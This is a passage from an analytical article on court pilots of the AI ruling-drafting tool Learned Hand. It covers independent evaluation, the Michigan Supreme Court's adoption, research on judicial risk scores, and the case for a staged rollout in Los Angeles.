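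Court leaders may also find it awkward to call a $314,000 project a failure. An outside evaluator with access to the files and the tool's logs would have less at stake. The company could still help explain errors, but it should not choose the test motions or decide which errors are serious.

### The Michigan Supreme Court and other evidence

The Michigan Supreme Court is the most prominent court to have tested Learned Hand and then kept it. A working group of the Michigan Judicial Council (2024) had recommended pilot programmes for generative AI. The court began using Learned Hand in summer 2025, KFI AM 640 reports, and the company announced a contract that August.

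Learned Hand's announcement omits how many past cases pilot users tested before the contract, what errors they found and how they graded the results, so readers cannot tell whether the users measured correctness or agreement with earlier work. The decision to buy the product suggests that people at the court found it useful, but it is much weaker evidence that the drafts were accurate and no evidence that cases moved faster.

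The Michigan court also has more protection against a bad memo. Its seven justices decide cases together, so one of them may notice an omission that another missed. In Los Angeles, a single judge rules on each motion and may have hundreds of other cases waiting.

Most research on AI in courts concerns risk scores, such as those COMPAS produces. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this work, considers separately how well a tool predicts, how it compares with people, and how its advice changes judges' decisions. It found that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges respond to the advice.

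A draft ruling may influence a judge more than a risk score because it comes with reasons and is ready to sign. But in Los Angeles too, it is useful to distinguish the quality of the tool's work from its effect on judges' decisions. The published criteria assess the tool's work and compare it loosely with a clerk's, but they do not address whether judges make better decisions after reading it.

### The case for a staged approach

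Slayton told CalMatters that the court was being "very deliberate and careful about how we use technology like this". Starting small suits that approach because the court can correct a flaw in the tool before staff across the county rely on its drafts.

If the tool works, a cautious rollout makes other judges and litigants wait for its benefits. That delay is easier to justify if the court learns something definite at each stage. For example, the court could require that the tool make no serious errors on 300 already decided motions before it drafts rulings in live cases, and that it measurably save time before the court pays for more judges to use it.

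Los Angeles is less able than Riverside to put off a decision on expansion, because its larger contract runs out in early 2027. Tapia's term as presiding judge ends before then, so a successor who had no part in launching the pilot may decide whether to renew the contract.
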